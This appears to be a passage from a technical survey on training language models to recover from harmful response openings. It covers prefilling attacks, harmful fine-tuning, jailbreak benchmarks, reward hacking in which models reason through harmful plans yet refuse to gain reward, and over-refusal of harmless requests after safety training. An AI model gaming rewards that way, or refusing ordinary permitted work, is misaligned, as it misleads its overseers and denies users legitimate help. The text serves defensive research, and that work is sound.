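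They argue that removing unsafe text from the pretraining data isn't enough, because a model can work out unsafe answers from safe facts. They demonstrated this with invented drugs and their effects. Stating which drug causes a harmful effect counted as safe, since patients need to know about side effects, but naming a drug for someone who asked how to cause that effect counted as unsafe. A model that had never seen an answer to such a request still gave one in 30.6% of cases when the opening of its response was imposed. With safety verdicts added to the same training data, the rate was 7.6%.

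In the main experiment, Li and colleagues pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of web text. It recognised 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for a model that had learned to write verdicts only during fine-tuning. It was also less likely to continue harmfully when the opening of its response was imposed. The fine-tuning data included recovery examples of the kind Qi and colleagues used, so the verdicts may not fully explain the model's ability to recover.

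In principle, this method should be less sensitive to depth than the others, because the model practises the same judgement throughout every document. But the experiment barely tests this, because the imposed openings were only 20 characters long, or roughly five tokens. A model that recovers from those could still fail to recover from an opening of 500 tokens.

The method adds computation during both training and use. The classifier has to process the entire pretraining corpus. If a verdict takes 5 tokens and a segment 130, the model must also process and generate about 4% more text. Longer responses are also more likely to be cut off by mistake, because a single unsafe verdict ends the response. If the model wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless segments, it would cut off about 2% of harmless 20-segment responses.

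Verdicts learned in pretraining aren't permanent. When the provider controlled later fine-tuning and could prompt the model to begin with a verdict, the model gave harmful responses 0% of the time after harmless fine-tuning and 7.0% after harmful fine-tuning. Without those protections, the rates were 20.8% and 79.5%. The method is therefore of limited use for models with public weights.

### Making the early decision more reliable

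If the first few tokens largely determine the rest of a response, a developer can also try to protect them. Qi and colleagues did this for models that customers fine-tune on their own data. Their modified loss multiplies the gradient for each token by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1+e^{-\beta_t\Delta_t}}$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the aligned model's log-probability for the token minus the fine-tuned model's. The weight starts at 1 and falls as fine-tuning makes the token more likely than it was before. For the second to fifth tokens, $\beta_t$ is 2, so an increase of 2 in log-probability reduces the weight to about 0.04. For tokens after the fifth, $\beta_t$ is 0.1 and the same increase leaves the weight at 0.90.

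After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses 4.6% of the time with this loss and 88.9% with the standard loss. On three ordinary tasks, the model scored 0.6 to 4.3 points lower with this loss than with the standard one. The loss protects the model's initial refusal, but it doesn't help once someone else has written the opening of the response.

*ShallowDefend*, from October 2026, gives the early tokens a more explicit role by having the model produce an assessment and a decision before each reply. The model assesses what the user wants and whether helping could cause harm, then decides whether to comply or refuse. The researchers trained this with reinforcement learning on conversations already labeled harmful or harmless. In the simpler of two versions, the model received a reward if its decision in the final turn matched the label and a reply followed.

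The training covers conversations in which the user gradually steers towards a harmful request. The table shows the average percentage of safe responses on five tests of such conversations, and the percentage of requests refused on XSTest and XSB, two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Model | Version | Safe responses | Refused on XSTest | Refused on XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Original | 59.9 | 10.0 | 30.0 |
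| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | New format, no training | 66.3 | 8.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | New format and training | 90.4 | 20.4 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 46.1 | 7.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | New format, no training | 71.8 | 14.8 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | New format and training | 93.4 | 26.4 | 56.8 |

The gains in safety are large, but it is hard to agree with the paper that the loss of helpfulness is "modest." After training, both models refused more than half of the harmless requests in XSB. The rate in everyday use would be much lower, because few everyday requests look as suspicious as these, but people who work in medicine or computer security might often have harmless requests refused. Average scores on general benchmarks changed by half a point or less.

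This method trains the model to make a good decision at the start of a new turn, after earlier turns have led it towards harm. It doesn't train recovery within a reply. If the model decides to comply and the reply then drifts, it makes no further assessment until the next turn. Developers can combine this method with recovery examples, which could cover that gap.

### When stopping is the wrong way to recover

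Most of these methods treat recovery as a refusal. Young points out that refusing partway through "may sometimes be worse than completing the response and providing context". For example, an answer about dangerous drug interactions might list the combinations first, then the warning signs and what to do in an emergency. A model that stops after the list has given the risky information without the safety advice. Likewise, an agent that abandons a change to a database halfway through may cause more damage than one that finishes or reverses it.

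The objection is strongest after the harm horizon, when a refusal no longer prevents harm but an explanation might still be useful. It is much weaker when a request is plainly meant to cause harm, because each further step of the answer makes the harm easier to carry out and a warning at the end would do little.

A model can recover without refusing. Qi and colleagues' loss works with any text in place of the refusal $r$, including a correction, a warning or a safe way to finish the task. A second version of *ShallowDefend*, which uses a judge model for the reward, lets the model redirect the user to something safe. On Qwen3-8B, this version refused 42.6% of XSB requests, compared with 56.8% for the first version, but it was also less safe. The change of reward may explain part of both differences. Li and colleagues' method ends most abruptly, because the text stops after an unsafe verdict.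 A provider could add a short explanation at that point.

To decide which kind of recovery to train, a developer can take a varied set of drifted prefixes and write several endings for each: an immediate stop, a refusal with an explanation, and a completed answer with corrections. Reviewers should then judge the whole text the user would receive, because a warning's usefulness depends on what came before it. The ending they prefer for each prefix can be its training target.

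## Reinforcement learning from flawed starting points

Supervised recovery examples show a model which words to write after a drifted prefix. Reinforcement learning needs only the prefix and a way to score the result, because the model tries its own ways of recovering and training reinforces those that score well. This suits reasoning models, which often write hundreds of words before they answer, giving them room to change course. But it works only if the model reaches states it needs to recover from during training.

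### Why ordinary runs contain few recoveries

Many current methods sample a group of responses to the same prompt and compare their rewards. In DAPO, a widely used algorithm of this kind, response $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes a response's tokens more likely if the response has a positive advantage and less likely if the advantage is negative. If every response in the group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

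The reward usually depends only on the final answer, and when a model already refuses at the start, training has almost no recoveries to reinforce. In the earlier two-token example, starting the run after the compliant token raises the second token's harm information a thousandfold, from 0.00009 to 0.09, with the same model and reward.

Reinforcement learning from a flawed start helps only if the model sometimes recovers from it. With a pass-or-fail reward and groups of 16 responses, a model that recovers 10% of the time produces at least one recovery in 81% of groups. At a 1% recovery rate, the figure is 15%. When a group has only one success, that response has an advantage of about 3.9, compared with −0.26 for each failure, so training reinforces it strongly. Supervised training on examples of recovery doesn't require the model to recover on its own, which is a reason to use it first on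 a model that almost never does.

### RECAP step by step

Peng and colleagues first posted their method, RECAP, in October 2025 and revised the paper in August 2026. It adds flawed starts to ordinary reinforcement learning:

1. Before training, other models write the flawed reasoning. For harmful requests it is unsafe reasoning from a weakly aligned model. For harmless requests that look harmful, it is over-cautious reasoning from a model tuned to refuse too much.
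2. For half of these requests, the model in training receives the request and up to 500 words of flawed reasoning. For the other half it receives only the request.
3. The model writes the rest of the reasoning and a final answer, 16 times per request.
4. Reward models score only the final answer, for safety if the request is harmful and for helpfulness if it is harmless.
5. The update covers only the tokens that the model wrote after the supplied part.

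As in supervised recovery training, the last step keeps the model from learning to write the flawed text itself.

The training set had 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 over-refusal prompts and 3,000 mathematics prompts. The mathematics prompts had no flawed starts. The baselines were two supervised methods with their own safety data (STAR and SafeChain), supervised fine-tuning on RECAP's prompts, and DAPO on the same prompts without flawed starts. The comparison with DAPO is the most useful because it isolates the effect of the flawed starts. The table shows percentages, and higher is better in every column. WildJailbreak and Fortress disguise harmful requests, and the last two columns measure helpfulness on harmless requests.

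| Model | Training | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT, flawed reasoning supplied | WildJailbreak | Fortress | XSTest | Fortress, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSLlama-8B | None | 57.8 | 45.1 | 24.4 | 60.8 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| DSLlama-8B | DAPO | 96.8 | 79.2 | 72.9 | 68.9 | 78.0 | 82.8 |
| DSLlama-8B | RECAP | 99.7 | 98.7 | 88.8 | 86.8 | 91.9 | 91.8 |
| DSQwen-14B | None | 68.7 | 49.2 | 34.4 | 57.9 | 96.0 | 95.0 |
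| DSQwen-14B | DAPO | 99.0 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 67.9 | 96.8 | 95.0 |
| DSQwen-14B | RECAP | 99.0 | 98.1 | 91.7 | 80.2 | 96.8 | 97.6 |

Peng and colleagues report average gains over DAPO of 12.3% on direct harmful requests, 21.0% on jailbreak benchmarks and 7.8% on helpfulness. These are relative gains, equal to about 10, 15 and 6 percentage points. Nearly all of the gain on direct requests comes from the version that supplies flawed reasoning, where scores rose by about 18 points. DAPO had left little room for improvement on the ordinary version. Most of the gain in helpfulness comes from the Llama model, which DAPO had made much more likely to refuse. Mathematics scores did not fall on either model.

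When the models were given flawed reasoning to start from, DAPO alone raised their scores by more than 30 points, so rewarding final answers does train recovery to some extent. Both models were weakly aligned initially and presumably wrote plenty of their own unsafe reasoning early in training. A model that already refuses almost everything would get less practice recovering from such reasoning.

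The jailbreak results are the best evidence that RECAP teaches more than a response to supplied reasoning, because those tests supplied none. On WildJailbreak, the model trained with RECAP reconsidered its reasoning in 74.2% of cases, compared with 43.9% after DAPO. When flawed reasoning was supplied, 69% of first reconsiderations came after the first quarter of the model's own reasoning. That reasoning averaged about 200 tokens in the 14-billion-parameter model, so a quarter is about 50 tokens, and the earlier caution about 50-token test windows applies here too.

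### The share and length of flawed starts

In experiments on DSLlama-8B, Peng and colleagues varied the share of prompts given a flawed start and the length of those starts. They used the 2,000 safety and over-refusal prompts and supplied flawed reasoning only for harmful requests.

| Flawed starts | StrongREJECT, flawed reasoning supplied | WildJailbreak | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 | 69.2 | 90.4 |
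| 25% of harmful prompts | 95.2 | 67.2 | 96.0 |
| 50% | 96.5 | 79.3 | 92.0 |
| 75% | 96.8 | 85.8 | 91.2 |
| 100% | 97.4 | 80.4 | 89.8 |
| 100 words long | 93.0 | 73.9 | 92.4 |
| 300 words | 96.8 | 79.5 | 92.0 |
| 500 words | 98.4 | 83.7 | 91.2 |
| 700 words | 97.1 | 80.6 | 86.8 |

Supplying flawed reasoning for a quarter of the harmful prompts produced most of the gain in recovery but didn't help on WildJailbreak. When all the harmful prompts came with flawed reasoning, the WildJailbreak score fell back, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the model never practising how to start its own reasoning on a harmful request. When the supplied reasoning was 700 words long, helpfulness fell by more than four points, and they suggest that the model had come to depend on the supplied text. The Fortress safety score still rose at that length, from 83.0 to 86.5. As a compromise, they supplied 500 words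 of flawed reasoning for half of the harmful prompts.

They also tried training the model on harmful requests with *sound* reasoning supplied as the start of its response. Its WildJailbreak safety score was 33.9% after training with sound starts, 63.4% with no supplied starts and 89.5% with unsafe starts. When given a sound start, the model can earn a high reward by continuing it, so it doesn't learn to start safely on its own or to recover from an unsafe start.

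### What training in both directions rules out

If training supplied only unsafe reasoning for harmful requests, a model could earn full reward by refusing after any supplied start. Over-cautious reasoning for harmless requests makes that shortcut fail. A model that learned to do the opposite of whatever the reasoning proposed would still pass, however:

| Request | Supplied reasoning | Always refuse | Always reverse | Judge the request |
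|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Unsafe | Right | Right | Right |
| Harmless | Over-cautious | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Harmful | Sound | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Harmless | Sound | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

RECAP supplies reasoning only for the first two rows. In the other half of the training runs, the model writes its own reasoning and loses reward if it reverses a sound line of thought. This guards against reversing sound supplied reasoning as long as the model treats it like its own. If the model can tell the two apart, it could reverse supplied reasoning and follow its own. Supplying some sound reasoning for both kinds of request would close this gap, though the last ablation is a reason to keep its share small. The direct test would be how a RECAP-trained model continues from sound reasoning, which Peng and colleagues do not report.

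Some evidence suggests that the over-cautious starts help with over-refusal. With only unsafe starts, XSTest helpfulness fell from 96.0% to 89.8% as their share rose, as expected if the model learned to always refuse. With starts in both directions, RECAP scored 13.9 points higher than DAPO on the Llama model. But that run also included mathematics prompts, so comparing the two experiments can't separate the effect of the starts' direction from that of the training mix.

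### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

Rewarding only the answer has another weakness, because a model can reason through a harmful plan, refuse at the end and collect the full reward. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*. They measured awareness of harm, the share of responses whose reasoning contains at least one sentence that recognises the harm and uses it as grounds to stop, refuse or redirect. When they imposed an unsafe opening on the reasoning of DS-Qwen3-8B, the untrained model answered safely 87.9% of the time but showed awareness only 53.4% of the time.

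Their method, SARA, also rewards the reasoning. For a harmful request the reward is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}R_{\text{reasoning}}\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}R_{\text{answer}}$$

where $N$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning and $k$ is the number before the first one that shows awareness. If none does, the first term is zero. Suppose the reasoning has 20 sentences, the fifth shows awareness, and the reward model scores the reasoning 0.9 and the answer 1. The total is 0.86. With no awareness it would be 0.5, while an answer-only reward would be 1 in both cases.

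SARA uses RECAP's flawed starts for half of its 2,000 training prompts. Zhou and colleagues also trained models with each method but without the flawed starts. The table shows percentages on StrongREJECT for imposed openings and on SafeChain for ordinary prompts.

| Model | Method | Flawed starts | Awareness, imposed opening | Safe answers, imposed opening | Awareness, ordinary prompt | Safe answers, ordinary prompt |
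|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Qwen3-8B | RECAP | No | 51.8 | 99.8 | 75.2 | 99.2 |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | RECAP | Yes | 57.8 | 99.4 | 71.0 | 98.8 |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | SARA | No | 62.9 | 92.1 | 89.0 | 97.8 |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | SARA | Yes | 75.1 | 97.4 | 72.8 | 95.4 |
| DS-Qwen2-14B | RECAP | No | 53.7 | 92.7 | 81.6 | 96.6 |
| DS-Qwen2-14B | RECAP | Yes | 70.9 | 99.0 | 75.8 | 96.6 |
| DS-Qwen2-14B | SARA | No | 76.4 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 95.2 |
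| DS-Qwen2-14B | SARA | Yes | 77.0 | 95.9 | 80.4 | 95.0 |

For SARA on DS-Qwen3-8B, training from flawed starts raised awareness under imposed openings from 62.9% to 75.1% but lowered it under ordinary prompts from 89.0% to 72.8%. The same trade-off appears in all four comparisons, although SARA's gain on the larger model was only 0.6 points. The rate of safe answers to ordinary prompts fell by at most 2.4 points, so checking only the answers would barely reveal the drop in awareness.

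A plausible reason is that the model gets no practice at starting its own reasoning when a run supplies the start. This would hurt SARA more than it hurts RECAP, because SARA's reward depends on how early the awareness appears.

The gains under imposed openings may also be somewhat inflated, because Zhou and colleagues generated the training starts and the test openings by the same procedure, whereas Peng and colleagues took theirs from different models. On DS-Qwen3-8B, RECAP's answers were already 99.8% safe under imposed openings without flawed starts, so adding them to training did not make the answers themselves safer.

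### Starting from the model's own unsafe reasoning

Text from another model may differ from the trained model's own mistakes. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead collects flawed starts from the current model. During training, a guard model labels the reasoning token by token. When it finds an unsafe stretch, the software cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe token and stores the prefix. Later runs start from the stored prefixes. New prefixes replace the oldest, so the collection is updated as the model changes.

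The *Self-ReSET* study also reran RECAP. Averaged over four jailbreak benchmarks, RECAP scored 4.9 points above DAPO on DS-Llama-8B, 3.4 above it on DS-Qwen-7B and 1.4 below it on Qwen3-8B. These results are much weaker than the 15-point average in the original paper. Different training prompts may explain some of the gap, and researchers may also tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's. The model family is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Peng and colleagues found a 10-point gain on WildJailbreak with Qwen3-4B. *Self-ReSET* beat DAPO by 8 to 16 points on the same four benchmarks.

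Its advantage was also large on reasoning that drifts gradually towards harm and is hard to recognise as unsafe. Its safety scores were 23.5% and 37% on two models, compared with 2.0% and 10.5% for RECAP, though most responses were still unsafe. The method can store only prefixes that the guard model flags, and the model being trained produces fewer of them as it becomes safer.

### On-policy distillation

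When the problem is gradual drift and not an unsafe opening, a single reward at the end says little about where a long response went wrong. On-policy distillation gives feedback at every token. A student model writes a response $y$, and a stronger teacher computes its own next-token probabilities along the student's text. Training then reduces the sum

$$\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

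Like DAgger, this method collects the expert's advice in states that the learner reaches, so *OPRD* (2026) describes it as eliminating the gap behind exposure bias. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) credits 2025 work at Thinking Machines Lab with establishing the method for ordinary models. It uses the method to repair the predictions of models compressed to very low numerical precision.

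Training a student on prefixes it wrote itself is not enough if the teacher can't recover from them either. In *O²PD*, Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a teacher continue mathematical solutions that a weaker student had begun. On their own, the teacher solved 85.8% of the problems and the student 73.8%. The teacher's accuracy fell as the student's part grew longer, so its guidance is least reliable late in a response, where a drifting student needs it most. In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this reversed exposure bias. They found that the teacher's predictions after the student's text increasingly diverged from its predictions after its own text. This is weaker evidence than the fall in accuracy, because the right next token differs between texts even when both are correct.

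Researchers have proposed several ways around the problem:

- Zu and colleagues train only on the first 20% of each response. The student's likeliest tokens also came to overlap more with the teacher's later on, where there was no direct training. This fits the earlier point that training on early tokens can change later behaviour. But a student that starts better also gives itself an easier prefix, so the result doesn't show that it recovers better from a bad one.
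- *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) stops the student's responses early to save computation, and tests a schedule that gradually lengthens them so that later tokens also receive feedback.
- *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) first trains the teacher, by reinforcement learning, to reach correct answers from the student's prefixes.
- Wang, Yan and colleagues go back to the last sound step when the student strays and let the teacher continue from there. The training text keeps the student's mistake and adds a transition and the teacher's correction, so the student sees an example of recovering from its own error. Average reasoning performance rose by about 3%.

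In their safety experiments, Fu and colleagues use on-policy distillation with the same model as student and teacher, giving only the teacher a safety instruction. For a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the rate of harmful continuations after an imposed opening was 53.2% when untreated, 14.3% after supervised training on the model's own safe responses, and 3.6% after distillation. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the rates were 26.6%, 8.2% and 0.4%. Supervised training alone therefore achieved most of the reduction. After distillation, two Qwen3 models produced no harmful content from any opening across 159 harmful behaviours. Against attackers who kept adapting their requests, distillation did worse than supervised training on three of the five models.

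The method evidently works for unsafe openings that the student often generates itself, as these weakly aligned models did. It also suits common mistakes in ordinary work and gradual drift, provided the training responses are long enough and the teacher can still provide good guidance. It does not cover drift beyond the length of the training responses or, like DAgger, prefixes that the student almost never generates. A developer worried about openings that someone else imposes on the model therefore still has to add them to the training data.

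### Checks after training

A developer should also train a second copy of the model with the same prompts and rewards but without flawed starting points, because ordinary reinforcement learning can account for much of the improvement. The developer should then test both copies by having them continue from sound and flawed reasoning, on both harmful and harmless requests. If the model abandons sound reasoning more often after training, it has partly learned to reverse course even when the reasoning is sound.

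Models also need a separate test on ordinary prompts, with one score for the reasoning and another for the answer. The judge should be different from the one that supplied the reward, since a model can learn to score well with a particular judge. Zhou and colleagues repeated their evaluation with two other judges, and SARA's lead over RECAP under imposed openings stayed between 15 and 18 points.

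The test should use flawed starts that differ from those in training, including reasoning from new sources, passages much longer than the trained length, drift that is hard to recognise and the model's own mistakes from long runs.

Recovery should also be tested within the answer. When Peng and colleagues replaced the entire reasoning with flawed text, a model trained with RECAP still gave safe answers at least 96% of the time. But the model wrote each answer from the first token, so this test has the same limitation as full-turn prefilling. To test recovery later in the answer, a tester has to place the flawed text partway through it.

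## Checking a response while it is being written

The remedies described so far change a model's weights. The software that runs a model can also intervene while the model is writing, by checking the unfinished response, adjusting the next-token probabilities or deleting text that has gone wrong. Some of these methods leave the model unchanged, so a developer can add them to a model that is already trained.

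### Reopening the assistant's turn

In a chat, a fixed sequence of tokens marks where the user's message ends and the assistant's response begins. In safety training, refusals usually come straight after this marker. Any-Depth Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in October 2025, has two versions, both of which insert the marker again partway through a response.

In one version, the software pauses at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and copies the response so far. It adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software shows the refusal to the user and ends the response. Otherwise it discards the copy, and the original response continues.

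The other version uses a hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer of the network computes for a token, instead of a trial continuation. The software adds the marker to the copy and reads the hidden state at one of the marker's tokens. A linear classifier converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability that the response is harmful. If the probability is high, the software ends the response.

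To train the classifier, Zhang and colleagues collected about 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful responses, cut them to 500 tokens and took a reading every 25 tokens. The classifier was more than 99.5% accurate on held-out responses across the model families they tested. Classifiers that read the last token of the response, without a marker, were consistently less accurate.

The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B. The middle column gives the range across four sets of harmful requests, each with an imposed opening of 500 tokens.

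| Check | Harmful responses stopped | Harmless XSTest requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Marker and trial continuation | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Marker and linear classifier | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |
| Asking the model whether its response was harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate 12-billion-parameter model | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model | 95.6–99.6% | 8.6% |

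The classifier kept refusal rates near 100% on every open model at depths up to 2,500 tokens. The trial continuation did worse on less aligned models, such as one from DeepSeek, because it depends on the model's own tendency to refuse.

The over-refusal figures count only the check's alarms, not the 14.0% of XSTest requests that Gemma refuses by itself. On seven ordinary benchmarks, the classifier flagged at most 1.8% of the harmless responses.

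On models with 8 billion parameters, a classifier check took about 25 milliseconds, roughly the time needed to write one token, and used 2 to 3 MB of memory. Running the classifier every 100 tokens would therefore add about 1% to the writing time, while trial continuations at the same interval would add up to 20%. The classifier's time and memory use barely grow with the length of the response, because it reuses calculations the model has already made. A separate guard model needed nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 MB to check a 10,000-token response.

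The classifier may have achieved its near-perfect results partly by learning to recognise the style of the misaligned model that wrote the imposed openings in the test. Its harmful training examples came from that same model, while its harmless ones came from public collections. Style is unlikely to be the main explanation, though, because the classifier also worked on harmful text that Gemma wrote itself. When attackers manipulated the request instead of the response, the classifier cut their success rate from over 50% to 2%.

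### Recognising harm and acting on it

Zhang and colleagues conclude that aligned models contain information about whether their text is harmful, even while they continue it. If that is right, a model's failure to recover doesn't prove that training had no effect on later positions, because the information may be present but unused. But a classifier can also find a pattern that has little to do with harm, or one that doesn't affect what the model writes.

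Classifiers on hidden states often learn superficial patterns. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such classifiers to recognise harmful requests. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out requests from the same datasets but fell sharply on requests from other datasets. One classifier for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99.5% to 29.0%. When the researchers replaced the harmful content of requests with harmless content but kept the phrasing, the classifiers still marked most of the edited requests as harmful. They also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless requests in XSTest. Any-Depth Alignment's rate on the same set was 0.4%, measured on responses rather than requests, which suggests that its classifier relies much less on alarming words.

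**The marker may create the judgement that the classifier detects.** Zhang and colleagues tracked several internal features linked to refusal while Gemma 2 processed one harmful response. The features were almost inactive during the harmful text and became active at the inserted marker. The model may therefore assess the response only when the marker prompts it to. Because the marker also signals a new turn, the model could refuse in the trial continuation even if training had taught it nothing about recovering at later positions.

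Hidden states contain some information about harm even without a marker. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked the hidden states at every token while models responded to manipulated requests. At the end of the request, the hidden states often resembled those for harmless requests, but they moved towards those for harmful requests as the response went on. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) trains a classifier on the hidden states of the first few tokens a model writes after an imposed opening.

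**The information the classifier uses may not come from alignment training.** A model that predicts harmful text well probably represents what the text is about, whether or not it was trained to refuse. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on harmful responses, the classifier still caught about 90% of harmful continuations. It also worked on the DeepSeek model, which often failed to refuse even after the marker. Both models had the information but did not reliably refuse. Running the same classifier on a base model would help to settle where the information comes from. If it worked just as well there, its success on aligned models would be little evidence of what alignment training changed at later positions.

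To show that a model's output depends on a signal they can read inside it, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model behaves differently. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) did this with reasoning models in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*. They trained a classifier to predict refusal from hidden states. In poorly aligned models, its score stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that end the reasoning. They traced the drop to a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling about 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. These models evidently had a tendency to refuse that other parts of the network suppressed.

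Disabling parts of a network can also change its behaviour just by damaging it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) controls for this in a test where Llama-3.1-8B must answer hazardous multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Disabling the heads that favour a letter raised the estimated probability of refusal from under 1% to about 5%, while disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers had almost no effect. The suppression was therefore specific to the heads that favour a letter, but disabling them restored only a little of the refusal behaviour, and even less in Qwen3-8B.

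In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, the direction that the classifier reads in the hidden state is nearly perpendicular to the direction that researchers adjust to make a model refuse. This is a reason to doubt that detection and refusal are closely linked, but not a decisive one, because many directions can separate the same two groups of texts and a classifier finds only one.

Neither of the head-disabling experiments imposed a long opening on the model. A more direct test would strengthen the classifier's direction in the hidden states of ordinary tokens deep in a harmful response, then measure whether the model recovered more often than with a random direction of the same size. The present evidence supports the limited inference that a model that fails to recover may still be able to tell harmful text from harmless text. It does not show whether alignment training taught the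 model to use that ability late in a response.

### Adjusting the probabilities

Contrastive decoding is the method with which Bach and colleagues suppressed base-favoured tokens during generation. For each such token $v$, the software replaces the aligned model's score with

$$s'(v) = s_{\text{aligned}}(v) - \alpha\big(s_{\text{base}}(v) - s_{\text{aligned}}(v)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppose a token that continues the harm has a score of 5 in the base model and 3 in the aligned model, while a token that begins a refusal has a score of 0 in the aligned model and is not base-favoured. The aligned model is then about 20 times as likely to continue as to refuse. With $\alpha = 2$, the harmful token's score falls to −1, and refusal becomes 2.7 times as likely as continuing.

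The method can only amplify differences between the two models, so it wouldn't change the scores if alignment training had left the predictions after a harmful opening unchanged. The fall in harmful continuations from 47.5% to 0.2% after a four-token opening therefore suggests that training had moved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's predictions in a useful direction, but often not far enough to change the response. This is evidence only about positions just after the fourth token, and the differences might be too small to help at position 500.

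Contrastive decoding requires keeping both models in memory and running each one for every token, which roughly doubles the computation if they are the same size. Bach and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle to deployment and developed their training method, targeted completion, partly to avoid it. Scores on eight of nine ability benchmarks changed by at most 1.2 points, but the score on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, fell from 53.3% to 48.6%. None of the nine benchmarks measures over-refusal.

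Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, revise the whole response at once. Their method, SEA, starts from a draft and treats the token scores at every position as numbers it can adjust. Each step moves all of them together:

$$y^{(n+1)} = y^{(n)} + \eta\,\nabla_y\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \alpha\, r(x,y)\big] + \text{noise}$$

Here $y$ is the scores, $\eta$ is the step size, $r$ is a reward model's rating and $\alpha$ is its weight. The first term in the brackets keeps the text likely under the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. After 10 to 50 steps, the software converts the scores into text. An imposed opening stays fixed, but everything after it can change at the same time, so later parts of that text can influence earlier ones.

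Yuan and colleagues tested this on 50 harmful requests with openings of only a few tokens. An aligned Llama model with 1 billion parameters never continued harmfully, though with only 50 requests, the true rate of harmful continuations could be as high as about 6%. By contrast, generating 32 ordinary responses and keeping the one with the highest reward worked less well as the opening got longer.

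SEA took 5 to 9 seconds per response for an 8-billion-parameter model on two data-centre GPUs. The user can't see any text until the revision is finished, so SEA is a poor fit for chat services that show each word as the model writes it. It also has not yet been shown to work on the imposed openings of hundreds of tokens that defeat other methods.

### Taking text back

A model can also learn to discard its own mistakes. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to write a special reset token after an unsafe passage. The software then deletes everything up to that token and shows the user only what follows. (This was a different group from the one that developed Any-Depth Alignment.)

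After supervised fine-tuning on examples of resetting, Llama-3-8B reset in only 0.2% of its responses to the safety prompts. The researchers then used DPO with pairs that rewarded a reset after unsafe text and pairs that penalised a reset after safe text, and the reset rate rose to 49.9%. When testers forced responses to start with a compliant opening, the model continued harmfully 2.6% of the time, compared with 85.0% for a model trained on the same data without resets. For the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the rates were 11.6% and 50.4%.

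Many of the resets were probably unnecessary, because the model trained without them gave unsafe responses to only about 5% of the safety prompts. On the safety prompts, resetting made users wait about a second longer for the first useful token and reduced throughput by about 12%. The models almost never reset on ordinary prompts. A provider can make resets less frequent by lowering the reset token's score. A small reduction recovered most of the lost speed with similar safety, while a large one doubled the rate of unsafe responses.

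A full reset discards a long response even if only one sentence is bad. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains models to delete only the last $X$ tokens. The model writes one token that names the type of violation and another that gives the number of tokens to remove. The software hides the removed tokens from the user but keeps them in the model's context, so the model can take its mistake into account.

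The researchers first train the model on good answers with harmful passages inserted, so they always know the right place to return to. They then use reinforcement learning, with another language model as critic. A safe response or a successful correction earns 1, an uncorrected violation −1, an unnecessary deletion −0.5 and a failed correction −0.2. If corrections always succeeded, these rewards would favour deleting a passage once the chance that it was a violation exceeded about 43%. A developer who wanted fewer false alarms could increase the penalty for unnecessary deletions.

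On harmful requests from a collection of real chats, the trained model gave harmful responses 1% of the time, compared with 24% for the ordinary instruction-tuned model. When Sel and colleagues prevented deletions in the middle of responses, the rate was 7%, and when they prevented all deletions it was 18%. Most of the improvement therefore came from deleting text rather than from writing safer text in the first place. The same training reduced harmful output from 68–81% to 3–7% when attackers inserted harmful material partway through a response.

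### How often to check and when to stop

More frequent checks let less harmful text reach the user. If drift can begin anywhere and the software checks every 100 tokens, an average of about 50 harmful tokens appear before the next check. The software can hold back the latest 100 tokens until they pass the check, but at 25 milliseconds per token this delays the text by 2.5 seconds. The method in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) checks a random 20% of tokens instead. It checks most harmful passages soon after they begin, but about 11% of ten-token passages would contain no checked token.

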